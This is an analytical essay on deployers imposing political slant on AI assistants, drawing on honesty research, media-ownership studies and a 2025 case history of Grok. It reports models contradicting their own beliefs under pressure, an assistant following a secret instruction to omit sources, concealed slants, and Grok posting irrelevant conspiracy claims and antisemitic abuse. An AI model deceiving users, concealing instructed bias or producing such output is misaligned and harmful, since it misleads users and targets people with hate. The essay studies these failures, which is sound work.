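# Can deployers impose an ideological slant on an AI assistant without degrading its honesty?

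## Slant, honesty and the deployer's controls

The company that offers an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to users is its *deployer*. A deployer can push the assistant's answers to political questions to the left or the right by writing instructions, choosing the sources the assistant consults, or paying for extra training. A *slant* is a consistent tilt towards one political side in what an assistant says, leaves out, cites or emphasises. Deployers can produce a slant, but it is less clear whether they can produce one on, say, taxes and immigration without changing anything else. A slant is *contained* if it appears on the topics the deployer chose and leaves factual accuracy and answers on other topics unchanged. Any change outside the chosen topics is *spillover*.

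### What a deployer can change

A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic first pretrains a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. This sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. In post-training, the developer adjusts those numbers using example answers and ratings of answers until the model behaves like an assistant. When the assistant runs, it receives a *system prompt*, standing instructions that come before the user's message. Often it also uses retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and pastes what it finds into the model's input.

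The developer can control all of this. An outside deployer, such as a newspaper that rents a model to answer its readers, writes its own system prompt and chooses the documents. Some developers also sell *fine-tuning*, further training of the finished model on a smaller set of examples. If the developer has released the parameters for download, an outsider can redo nearly everything after pretraining. Some companies are both developer and deployer, as xAI is with Grok.

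A system prompt does not change the model itself. The model processes the deployer's text and the user's message as one run of text, and post-training has taught it to give the deployer's part precedence. If the deployer deletes the prompt, its effect is gone by the next conversation. Neumann, Kirsten and colleagues (2025) describe in *Position is Power* how the model's provider writes a base layer of instructions, deployers and other developers append their own without seeing each other's additions, and the user sees none of it. Most platforms also instruct their models to keep the prompt secret, according to *From Bias to Positionality* (2026), although outsiders have reconstructed some prompts by probing running systems. The same paper also warns deployers that a position stated in the prompt is not always reflected in the model's behaviour.

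Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. The deployer supplies questions paired with the answers it wants. For each pair, the training software computes how probable the model makes the wanted answer and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that probability. After enough passes, the model shows the new behaviour without instructions in the prompt. Training can be expected to have some effect on other subjects, because the parameters behind an answer about wages also help produce answers about vaccines or computer code, and nothing in the procedure limits the effects to political answers. Prompts can also affect other subjects, since the model processes them before every question, including non-political ones.

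### Honesty and accuracy

An assertion is accurate if it is true, regardless of what the model takes to be true. Whether it is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes is false, intending that person to believe it. A lie can therefore turn out to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing this is false, but by bad luck the comrade is there. Someone who repeats a falsehood in good faith is mistaken but not lying.

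Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, put the relations into logic. A system is honest, in their narrow sense, if it states only what it believes; undeluded if it believes only what is true; and truthful if it states only what is true. Chain the first two together and the third follows:

states(S) ⇒ believes(S) ⇒ S is true

When an assistant says something false, either it contradicted its own belief or its belief was wrong, and a deployer could have caused either.

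Researchers have had to give "belief" a working meaning for language models. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked models about a fact three times in neutral terms, plus two indirect questions if the fact was a yes-or-no matter, and counted a consistent answer as the belief. They then put the model under pressure to say otherwise, for instance by having it write promotional or official text, and checked whether its statement contradicted the belief. No model they report on was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). These models date from early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the result is still a good reason to measure accuracy and honesty separately. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research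 Priorities* (2025) treats honesty as undefined for practical purposes when researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true.

A deployer could get a model past a test like the one above by fine-tuning it until even its neutral answers are wrong. Evans and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which a company spokesperson sincerely repeats something that other staff know to be false. One might well say the company has lied, even though she has not. Evans and colleagues therefore prefer a standard that ignores belief and forbids *negligent falsehoods*, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false where the system could feasibly have known it. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, reply that the problem is too narrow a notion of honesty. They argue that a speaker who arranges to believe a falsehood in order to repeat it sincerely is using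 an honest statement as a means to a dishonest end. Their example is a detective who takes a pill to become a flat-earther temporarily. When a deployer does the arranging, the same reasoning makes the deployer the dishonest party.

True statements can also mislead. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she replies that he has been ill for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him last night. Philosophers call such a reply a palter. Most of them deny that it is a lie, but hardly anyone would call it honest. An honest assistant therefore asserts only what it believes to be true and creates no false impressions by omission, framing or concealment. This standard is close to what Evans and colleagues call "broad" truthfulness, which they thought desirable but too vague to enforce. It is indeed vague, as becomes clear when one tries to sort particular answers.

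### One question, five answers

Suppose a user asks whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. Economists have studied this for nearly a century and still disagree. They usually measure the effect with the own-wage elasticity, which is the percentage change in the affected workers' employment divided by the percentage change in their pay. Dube and Zipperer (2024), in *Own-Wage Elasticity*, found a median of −0.13 across 72 studies in academic journals. At that median, a minimum-wage rise that lifts these workers' pay by 10% reduces their employment by about 1.3%, and the job losses offset about 13% of the potential gain in earnings.

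Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, think the recent findings of little or no job loss are fragile. They reexamined an influential study that had found no net job loss from 138 American minimum-wage increases. That study measured jobs as a share of population, but population tends to fall after an increase, which can hide a loss. When they held population constant, they found significant job losses.

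A balanced answer might read: "Probably some, but usually not many. The typical published estimate implies small losses. Some economists find larger ones, especially in restaurants, and the two camps disagree about method." The table gives four slanted answers, each in two versions, one for each side. The wordings are invented.

| Answer | Tilted against a rise | Tilted in favour of a rise |
|---|---|---|
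| Selective | "A 2026 reanalysis found that higher minimum wages reduce employment, especially in restaurants." | "A study of 138 rises found that jobs lost below the new minimum were almost exactly offset by jobs gained just above it." |
| Loaded | "The typical study concedes that government wage mandates wipe out jobs, and more careful work puts the toll higher." | "After decades of scare stories, the typical study finds a sliver of lost jobs. A few holdouts insist on more." |
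| Openly advocating | "This assistant speaks for restaurant owners who oppose the rise. Here is our case that it will cost jobs." | "This assistant speaks for a union that supports the rise. Here is our case that workers gain more than they lose." |
| False | "Every study finds heavy job losses." | "No study has ever found job losses." |

The two false answers are easy to judge because they are inaccurate, and they are also lies if the model answers differently when the question is neutral.

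The selective answers are true but misleading, because a user who asks what minimum wages do and hears of one study will reasonably suppose that it represents the research. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues explain such cases with the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of cooperative conversation, one of which is to be as informative as the exchange requires. A speaker can deliberately break that rule while believing everything she says. Every answer leaves something out, and nobody wants to hear about 88 studies, but an omission matters when the missing fact would change the user's conclusion, as it would here. Evans and colleagues suggest that users could check for this by asking the assistant whether a trusted third party would judge its last statement misleading, though the check works only if the assistant answers that question truthfully.

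Loaded wording is a harder case, because the evidence for both sides is there. Organisations often use it. In 2019 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the effects of bills for the US Congress, assessed a $15 federal minimum wage. Fantozzi (2019), writing for the restaurant trade, reported raises for 17 million workers and put the 1.3 million lost jobs in the heading, with a likely range from zero to 3.7 million further down. The Economic Policy Institute's *CBO report shows broad benefits from higher minimum wage* gave as its "key fact" that the benefits to low-wage workers far exceed the costs. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Effects on Employment and Family Income* put the net effect on total family income at minus 0.1%. The three could leave a reader with quite different impressions, even if none contains a false sentence.

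A deployer can apparently get slanted answers from an assistant without asking for them. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations six facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse, in each of 160 invented scenarios. They changed only the system message. One version asked for a neutral summary, and the other named an institution's aim, such as raising enrolment, without saying how to pursue it. The models included 99.6% of adverse facts under the neutral message and 98.5% under the other, but they presented the facts differently. When the message named an aim, favourable facts came earlier in all 12 configurations, significantly so in 11. The wording also shifted towards the institution's aim in all 12, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1. The effect was strongest in scenarios about media, workplaces and finance, and close to zero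 for most models in legal ones. The study tested institutional goals rather than partisan ones, and an AI judge did the scoring.

Reasonable people disagree about open advocacy. Its defenders can point to lawyers, who may keep quiet in court about facts that hurt their clients, so long as they do not mislead the court. Everyone knows a lawyer's role, so this silence betrays nobody's trust. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues add the example of a creationist teacher who teaches evolution as the curriculum requires. She asserts things she does not believe, but she is not being dishonest, because she speaks as a teacher. By the same logic, an assistant that says it speaks for the union can argue the union's case.

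Unlike a lawyer, however, an assistant has no settled role. People use the same system as a research assistant, a friend and a doctor, sometimes within one conversation, and Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that without an agreed role there is no firm standard for what honesty requires of it. A court also hears from a lawyer on the other side, whereas a user alone with an assistant has only the disclaimer. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, favour labelling biased output in some settings because it leaves users free to judge, but warn that a label does not remove the harm biased content can do. Declared advocacy seems honest when the facts stay true and users see the declaration when they rely on the answer, so a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

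### Why "unslanted" is contested

An opponent of minimum wages could fairly call even the balanced answer slanted, because it leads with a median that Dube and Zipperer compiled, and both of them co-wrote the study of 138 minimum-wage rises that Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez attack. Fisher and colleagues argue that every choice has this problem, since the political centre is itself a position and refusing to answer tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Giving equal space to a strong and a weak view also misleads.

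Baseline models have leanings, so a deployer cannot assume that the model it starts from is neutral. Training on facts may not remove them. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score answers during post-training, only on true and false statements, after removing the explicitly political ones they found. The models then scored 13,855 matched pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. In 11 of 12 set-ups, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, though the right-leaning ones did better on taxation. The researchers could not find the cause, which may lie in quirks of the training data, so the result does not prove that truth leans left. It does mean that making a model accurate and making it even-handed can be different goals.

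A deployer that tilts an assistant to the right may therefore say that it is correcting a tilt to the left, and it may be partly right. The practical response is to compare the slanted assistant with the same model without the deployer's intervention, and to check both against the facts.

### Four ways a slant can damage honesty

*False assertion* is the most obvious kind of damage to honesty. For example, the assistant might say that no study has found job losses, when in neutral conditions it would say that some have. If fine-tuning has changed the neutral answer too, a test for lying will miss the problem, so a test of accuracy is needed to catch it.

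In *misleading omission*, each sentence passes a fact-check but the user still ends up with a false belief. The selective answers do this, and so do loaded ones when their order or wording distorts the size of an effect. The experiment by Giannouris and colleagues suggests that counting which facts an answer includes is a poor way to detect misleading omission.

*Concealment* means hiding the slant itself. If a user asks whether the assistant has instructions to favour one side, and it falsely denies having them, it is lying. Whether silence is deceptive is more debatable. Some philosophers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry hold that one can deceive by letting a person go on believing something false; others say that keeping someone in the dark is not deceiving them. But a user who thinks a slanted assistant is neutral has a false belief, rather than merely lacking information,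 and the deployer benefits from that belief. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues discuss an accountant who keeps a promise to the boss to lie to the auditors, and is thereby honest towards the boss and dishonest towards the auditors. An assistant that follows a secret instruction to slant its answers is in much the same position between deployer and user.

*Spillover*, in which training on one subject changes an assistant's answers on others, is the side effect a deployer is least likely to notice. If a deployer trains an assistant on its own side's answers about the minimum wage, the assistant's answers on gun control may also shift, or it may begin to misreport evidence about vaccines. Some spillover leaves honesty intact. An assistant that also becomes openly more favorable to tax cuts has a slant its deployer failed to contain, but it hasn't deceived anyone. Spillover damages honesty when it introduces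 falsehoods or a hidden tilt on subjects where users have no reason to expect them.

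## How media owners change coverage

Researchers have tried for decades to measure how the owners of newspapers and broadcasters change coverage. A paper in a conservative town may be conservative because its owner wants conservative news, which economists call *supply-side slant*, or because its readers want it, which they call *demand-side slant*. The paper could look the same either way. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to study owners who have papers in many different places, or outlets that change owners but keep the same audience.

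### Measuring slant by vocabulary

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, compared newspapers that shared an owner but served different towns. To measure slant across hundreds of newspapers, they used the language of Congress, where politicians choose their words for effect. Conservative opponents of the federal estate tax coined the name "death tax", and Republicans trained their members to use it. In 2005 Republicans in Congress used "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats used "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Using "death tax" in news articles therefore makes a newspaper's language slightly more like a Republican's, whatever the articles report.

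Gentzkow and Shapiro built their index in four steps:

1. They counted the two- and three-word phrases that each member of Congress used in 2005.
2. They kept the 1,000 phrases that best distinguished the parties, after dropping those too rare or too common in newspapers to be useful.
3. For each phrase *p*, they fitted a straight line relating a member's use of it (as a share of that member's uses of all 1,000) to the member's politics. Their measure of politics was George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in the member's district or state. The line has an intercept *a* and a slope *b*, and a positive slope marks a Republican phrase.
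4. For each newspaper, they computed its own share *f* for every phrase and found the vote share ŷ that best fitted all the lines together:

ŷ = Σ b(f − a) / Σ b²

The result estimates how Republican the newspaper's district would be if the newspaper were a member of Congress.

Suppose Congress had only two members, a Democrat and a Republican, who each used the phrases "death tax" and "estate tax" at their party's real rate. Bush won 40% of the vote in the Democrat's district and 60% in the Republican's. "Death tax" makes up 15.2% of the Democrat's uses of the two phrases and 88.8% of the Republican's. Plotting those shares against Bush's vote share gives a line with a slope of 3.68 and an intercept of −1.32. The line for "estate tax" has a slope of −3.68 and an intercept of 2.32.

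In 2005 the *Washington Post* used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", so "death tax" made up 6.8% of its total. Its score is:

ŷ = [3.68 × (0.068 + 1.32) − 3.68 × (0.932 − 2.32)] / (3.68² + 3.68²) ≈ 0.38

The more conservative *Washington Times* used "estate tax" only 1.3 times as often, and the same calculation gives it 0.48. The scores put the papers in the right order, but a score below 0.5 doesn't mean the *Washington Times* is liberal. Two phrases are far too few to show that, and even the full index only compares newspapers with each other, not with a standard of unbiased reporting.

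The full index is also noisy. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied it to members of Congress, the scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the members' known politics. Squaring that gives 0.37, so if newspapers are as hard to score as politicians, about 63% of the variation in measured slant is noise.

### Readers or owners?

Gentzkow and Shapiro used the index to confirm that papers in more Republican areas use more Republican language. They then tested whether owners influenced the slant of 429 local dailies. If owners set the slant, papers with the same owner should use similar language wherever they are. Many ownership groups were spread widely enough to test this. The New York Times Company, for instance, also owned papers in Sarasota, Florida, and Spartanburg, South Carolina.

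Gentzkow and Shapiro found little evidence that owners influence their newspapers' slant. The correlation between a paper's slant and the average slant of other papers with the same owner was 0.29, but owners tend to buy papers in similar places. Once they accounted for the local vote and the state, the correlation fell to 0.09, too weak to distinguish from chance. Political donations by the owning firms and their executives did not predict slant either. Among papers in the same state, readers' politics explained 22% of the variation in slant, while the owner's identity explained 4%, which was not distinguishable from zero. If nearly two-thirds of the variation is noise, readers' politics explained more than half of the rest.

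Gentzkow and Shapiro's evidence suggests that newspapers follow their readers' politics, rather than the other way round. When they predicted each area's politics from its past church attendance, which a newspaper is unlikely to affect, the relationship between local politics and slant was about the same. Owners also had a plausible motive to follow their readers, because papers sold better in postcodes that shared their politics. Moving one standard deviation away from the most profitable slant would have cost the average paper about 18% of its variable profit, although that estimate is imprecise.

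The index averages a year of coverage on every subject, so an owner who interferes only with coverage of one bill would hardly affect it. Gentzkow and Shapiro acknowledge this, citing research that found newspapers covered the 1996 Telecommunications Act more favourably if their parent companies stood to gain from it. A deployer that wants a slant on one or two topics is more like that kind of owner than like the average newspaper chain.

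### What happened when Sinclair bought stations

A sale tests an owner's influence more directly, because the owner changes overnight while the audience stays the same. Sinclair Broadcast Group, which has a conservative reputation, has bought many local television stations and is one of their largest owners in the United States. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Media Consolidation Means Less Local News, More Right Wing Slant* recounts that in 2017 Sinclair hired a former Trump White House official and required all its stations to run his commentaries. The following year it ordered its anchors to read an identical script about "fake news".

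Martin and McCrain (2019) studied a group of stations that Sinclair bought in September 2017, ten of which, in seven markets, produced their own news. They had transcripts from 743 stations across the country for June to December of that year, cut into 7.4 million segments of two and a half minutes. Software sorted the segments into topics by the words that tend to occur together. The researchers then compared changes, a method known as difference-in-differences:

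effect = (after − before, at the bought stations) − (after − before, at other stations in the same markets)

A hurricane or a scandal in Washington affects both groups of stations, so the subtraction largely removes its effect. The subtraction also removes lasting differences between the stations and between their audiences.

After the purchase, the share of airtime on national politics rose by about three percentage points, roughly a quarter of its usual level, while the share on local politics fell by about one and a half points. To measure slant in segments mostly about national politics, Martin and McCrain adapted Gentzkow and Shapiro's index, which is based on congressional speech. The bought stations had leaned slightly left before the sale. They then moved right by about one standard deviation among local stations, a big move for a local station but a small one on the scale of Congress.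 A second version of the index, based on the language of Fox News and MSNBC, gave similar results.

Viewer demand did not drive the change in coverage. If it had, the acquired stations should have gained viewers. Instead, they lost an estimated 600 households per programme, about 2.5% of a typical audience, although the true change could have been zero.

Ideology was probably not Sinclair's only motive. Martin and McCrain found that Sinclair increased coverage of foreign policy and of Trump's scandals by similar amounts, and a purely partisan owner would have had reason to play down the scandals. National stories cost less per station because Sinclair can produce them once and broadcast them on all its stations. Some of the change may have come from saving money, even if it suited the owner's politics.

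Their findings are compatible with those of Gentzkow and Shapiro. The 4% is an average over many owners, most of whom may care more about sales than politics, and one owner can behave differently without changing that average much. Owners also have more freedom to change coverage on local television, because people also watch it for the weather, sport and crime, and put up with the politics that comes with them.

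### Studies that found no shift to the right

Another study, by Justin Blankenship and Chris Vargo, found no clear conservative shift at six stations in Nebraska, Montana and California after Sinclair bought them. The researchers analysed 346,586 stories from before and after the purchases. According to CU Boulder's account, *Media consolidation takes toll on local news but doesn’t necessarily bias coverage*, the stations covered party politics less than before and produced far less news, with one Montana station falling from 410 stories a week to 160.

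The two teams examined different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Martin and McCrain on both slant and topics. Blankenship and Vargo studied the stations' websites, according to the abstract in GDELT Project's *The Effect Of Corporate Media Ownership On The Depth Of Local Coverage*, and a commentary that every station must broadcast may not appear there. They also measured which issues the stations covered, so a story about immigration counts the same whether the reporter writes "illegal aliens" or "undocumented workers". Martin and McCrain's index detects such differences in wording. With six stations, it is also hard to separate one owner's effect from other changes in local news at the time.

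Wanner, Hager and Field (2025), in *Does Local News Stay Local?*, analysed the captions of YouTube videos from eight stations that Sinclair bought between 2014 and 2017. After the purchases, the stations talked less about school, snow and football and more about presidents and terrorism. Before the purchases, the words used in contexts most like those of "black" were mainly colours and clothes, but afterwards they included "racial" and "racism". The stations' use of politically charged words moved closer to that of both Fox News and CNN, without favouring either. The researchers suspect that their method was not sensitive enough to detect a shift towards one side, and add that the two channels were less polarised in those years than they later became.

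Studies that relied on human readers have also found little slant. Hedding and colleagues, in *The Sinclair Effect* (2019), compared national political stories in three markets and found that Sinclair's stations used more of the style of cable news, although stations under all owners generally kept to traditional journalistic principles. Abdenour, Denneny and Maduneme, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Not-So-Terrible*, had people code 2,300 stories from 40 markets. They found lower overall quality at Sinclair's stations than at their competitors, but minimal evidence of political bias.

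The most likely explanation is that Sinclair shifted a small part of its output to the right, mainly national political coverage, and changed its choice of topics much more. A person reading a sample of everything a station produces could easily miss the rightward shift. Researchers who test an assistant on a broad mix of questions could miss a narrow slant in the same way.

### Owners differ

To test whether Sinclair is unusual, *Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and Ornaghi, 2026) extended the comparison to the two other large station groups, Nexstar and Gray. It used transcripts from 2013 to 2019 to count how often each newscast mentioned local places and local politicians. These counts measure how local the news is, not whether it leans left or right.

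The three owners affected local coverage differently. An average newscast mentioned about 15 local places. That number fell by about 1.5 after Sinclair bought a station and rose by 1 to 1.4 after Nexstar bought one. Gray made no significant difference. Mentions of local politicians fell under Sinclair and rose under Nexstar, in both cases by 30–40% of the usual level. These differences remained when the researchers compared only stations within the same market, so each group's choice of markets cannot explain them.

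The owners' politics may explain some of the change in coverage. Sinclair's executives give money mostly to Republicans, while Nexstar's political action committee splits its donations evenly between the parties. Martin and colleagues suggest that Sinclair's leaders may value influence over national news for its own sake, but their evidence for this motive is indirect.

Audiences barely reacted to any of the three. For Sinclair, the researchers could rule out a fall in ratings of more than about 2.7%. One likely reason is that viewers cannot easily tell when a station has been sold, since the anchors, broadcast times and branding usually stay the same. Similarly, an assistant's users cannot easily tell when a deployer edits a system prompt they have never seen.

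### Slant by selection

These owners changed coverage in large part by changing which stories ran. Archer and Clinton (2017), in *Changing Owners, Changing Content*, examined this at *The Wall Street Journal*, which Rupert Murdoch bought in August 2007. They coded every weekday front-page story and editorial in the *Journal* and *The New York Times* over 27 months and compared how the two papers changed.

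| Share of items about politics | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal*, front page | 29.9% | 47.1% |
| *New York Times*, front page | 59.8% | 66.6% |
| *Wall Street Journal*, editorials | 78.9% | 86.8% |
| *New York Times*, editorials | 81.9% | 87.6% |

The *Journal*'s front page gained 17.3 points and the *Times*'s gained 6.8, which leaves about 10 points of the *Journal*'s gain that the period's general news does not explain. The two papers' editorials changed by similar amounts.

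Political stories still rose from 29.2% to 45.6% of the *Journal*'s front page when Archer and Clinton excluded all stories about candidates and campaigns, so the 2008 presidential election is unlikely to explain the whole increase. In selected weeks, political coverage rose by 21.3 percentage points in the *Journal*, compared with 3.5 in *USA Today* and 1.9 in *The Washington Post*. Archer and Clinton chose to measure how much politics the paper printed, not which side it favoured, so their results cannot show whether it moved to the right. The results also cannot show whether Murdoch wanted influence or expected politics to sell.

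A front page has limited space, so more of one subject means less of another. Pew Research Center counted the *Journal*'s front-page topics under Murdoch and found that health and medicine fell from 6% of the space in 2007 to 2% in most of the following years, while education fell from 3% to less than 1%. No reporter had to write anything false. An owner can change coverage considerably through selection alone, as in the selective rather than the false answer about the minimum wage described earlier.

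These choices can affect what an audience knows. Martin and colleagues found that local stations give more coverage to members of Congress whose districts contain a larger share of the station's market. Within a single district, people knew more about their representative in areas where television covered that representative more. The purchases by Sinclair, Nexstar and Gray had no clear effect on this knowledge, probably because most markets have several stations with their own news and each purchase changes only one of them.

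### A newsroom and a model

A newsroom's owner has to work through other people. Archer and Clinton cite research on Arthur Hays Sulzberger, the publisher of *The New York Times*, who sent his top editor 156 story suggestions between 1956 and 1962. The editor sometimes forwarded Sulzberger's memos as his own. Employees can resist. Some news directors at Sinclair's stations deliberately ran the compulsory commentaries when few people were watching, according to anecdotes in the CU Boulder account. After the conservative billionaire Sheldon Adelson bought the *Las Vegas Review-Journal* in 2015, reporters and editors left over limits on their freedom, particularly in covering Adelson's own affairs.

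Unlike a media owner, a deployer doesn't rely on journalists and editors to carry out its instructions. It adds a sentence to the system prompt, and that sentence applies to every conversation from then on. The model may follow the instruction badly, or decline because of how the developer trained it, but no editor can limit the instruction's reach by moving the content to a late-night slot. The staff who write the prompt can still object or talk to the press, but there are far fewer of them than there are journalists in a hundred newsrooms.

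A newspaper chain can let each paper's slant suit its own town, which is roughly what Gentzkow and Shapiro observed. A deployer with a single prompt gives users in Vermont and Wyoming the same slant, unless the prompt tells the model to adapt to each user's politics. The deployer could then cater to demand more finely than any newspaper, down to the individual user.

Outsiders could study Sinclair because its broadcasts are public. Martin and McCrain could search millions of broadcast segments, and the "fake news" script became notorious when the website Deadspin made a video of anchors across the country reading the same words. With an AI assistant, each user sees only their own conversations, and the deployer may have the only complete record. An outside researcher has to put questions to the assistant and hope they resemble what real users ask.

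Archer and Clinton needed *The New York Times* for comparison because nobody can read the *Journal* that the previous owners would have published in 2008. A researcher studying an assistant can make a more direct comparison by questioning the same model without the deployer's additions, if that version is available.

An editor decides which subjects reach the front page, but an assistant's user usually chooses the subject. The deployer therefore has less power over what people think about and more over which studies, sources and objections they hear about when they ask.

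The media research is least informative about whether a slant stays confined to its intended topics. When Murdoch's *Journal* printed more politics, health and education lost space, but different reporters wrote the remaining health stories, so the new emphasis had no direct way of making them less accurate. A model has no such division of labour, so only experiments on models can settle whether a political slant affects medical answers.

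## Slanting by instruction, as with Grok

The quickest way to slant an assistant is to add a sentence to its system prompt. This requires no training data, and Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that an assistant's behaviour can change without a full update of the model. The best-documented example is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users in its own app and replies publicly to posts on Musk's social network, X. In 2025 a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning". According to WBUR (2025), the answer then changed to a frequent concern of Musk's, "low fertility rates".

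### Why the effects are hard to bound

Nobody can work out in advance which cases a sentence in a system prompt will cover, as programmers can with a rule in ordinary software, because the model combines the sentence with each new question and produces whatever text the combination makes likely. A sentence permitting "politically incorrect" answers might produce a blunt case for tax cuts when a user asks about taxes and an ethnic slur when a user asks about somebody's surname, since people use the phrase to excuse both. The deployer never chooses between these readings, and users will ask questions its staff didn't think to try.

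Even an instruction about one narrow subject can affect a model's answers on others. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) wrote system prompts that cast a model as a believer in a particular conspiracy theory, such as Donald Trump's claim that Barack Obama planted a spy in his 2016 campaign, and told it not to mention the belief. They then asked it general political questions unrelated to the theory and compared its answers with those it gave under a neutral prompt.

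To make the comparison, they converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and averaged the lists for each prompt. They then shuffled the answers between the two prompts many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles left the averages at least as far apart as the real grouping did, they concluded that the prompt had changed the answers. Across three models, the test detected 185 of 186 biased prompts and wrongly reported a change in 2 of 114 comparisons where the prompt had stayed the same.

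A belief about one alleged plot therefore changed answers about politics in general. The example prompt encouraged this with an instruction for the model to let its values "subtly guide" its responses. The test also can't show whether the answers moved left or right, or whether they became less accurate.

### Two insertions in early 2025

In February 2025, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on the platform and to show its reasoning. The reasoning cited an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin blamed a new employee who had come from OpenAI. He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

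The instruction was fairly narrow, covering two people and one accusation. It was also a clear case of misleading omission, because a user who asks for the biggest spreader of misinformation will assume that the assistant has considered everyone. Users caught it only because xAI had left the prompt readable. Babuschkin wrote at the time that xAI had done so deliberately. The programmer Simon Willison quotes that post in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* and notes that it has since disappeared.

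The next insertion was much less contained. Early on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X to make it give "a specific response on a political topic", according to an xAI statement reprinted by VentureBeat. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, taxes and business software. There is no evidence of such a genocide, and some of the replies mentioned that South African courts had rejected the idea. So some of what Grok wrote was true, but it was irrelevant to the questions.

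The likely reason is that the instruction didn't say when it applied, but this is a guess because xAI's statement did not give the wording. The company called the change unauthorised but did not name who made it or explain how they had got around its review process. It promised stricter reviews and a 24-hour monitoring team. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

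### July 2025

In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. This was correct, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it. He also asked X users for training material that was "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Czopek found that their replies included claims that Michelle Obama is a man and that Covid vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

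On 6 July xAI added two instructions to Grok's published prompt. One was to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and the other was to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were "well substantiated". Soon afterwards, according to Fortune, a user reported that Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and had cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. That answer might have satisfied a deployer that wanted a right-wing slant.

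On 8 July the Grok bot on X began posting antisemitic abuse. A troll account using the name Steinberg had mocked children killed in a flood in Texas. Grok linked the surname to "anti-white" activism, and when a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler. It called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. That day xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims and switched off the bot's text replies. It later apologised for "horrific behavior".

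The company then rewrote the prompts several times within a week. The dates below come from xAI's statements and published prompts, as reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

| July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|
| 6 | xAI adds the lines on media bias and "politically incorrect" claims |
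| 7, about 11 pm Pacific time | By xAI's account, a code update brings old instructions back into the X bot |
| 8 | xAI deletes the "politically incorrect" line and pauses the bot |
| 11 | xAI instructs Grok to "not blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media |
| 15 | xAI again permits "politically incorrect" answers, and requires Grok to rely on its "independent analysis" |

xAI restored the wording with a stricter condition, that politically incorrect claims have "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. xAI also instructed Grok to look for sources representing all parties when a controversial question called for a search.

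### Was one line to blame?

Many people concluded that the "politically incorrect" line had made Grok talk like a Nazi. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" how such systems respond. NPR also traced the behaviour to that weekend's update.

xAI blamed a different set of instructions. It said that the update of 7 July had affected the X bot for 16 hours by adding text that it no longer meant to use. One of the old lines described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone and language of users' posts, according to eWeek. The result, xAI said, was that Grok drew on existing posts even when they contained extremist views, as Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reported.

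The timing fits xAI's account. The sixteen hours from 11 pm on 7 July end at 3 pm Pacific time on 8 July, about when the bot went quiet, whereas the published line had been in place since 6 July. Imitation would also explain why some of the worst replies came in threads where users had already posted bigoted remarks. When xAI restored permission for politically incorrect answers on 15 July, the surge of antisemitic replies did not recur.

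None of this rules out the published line as a cause, however. xAI removed it on the same day that it disabled the bot, so we can't tell from the end of the outburst which instructions had caused it. Nor can we tell from the later calm, because the restored wording was stricter and xAI said it had begun to block hate speech before Grok could post it.

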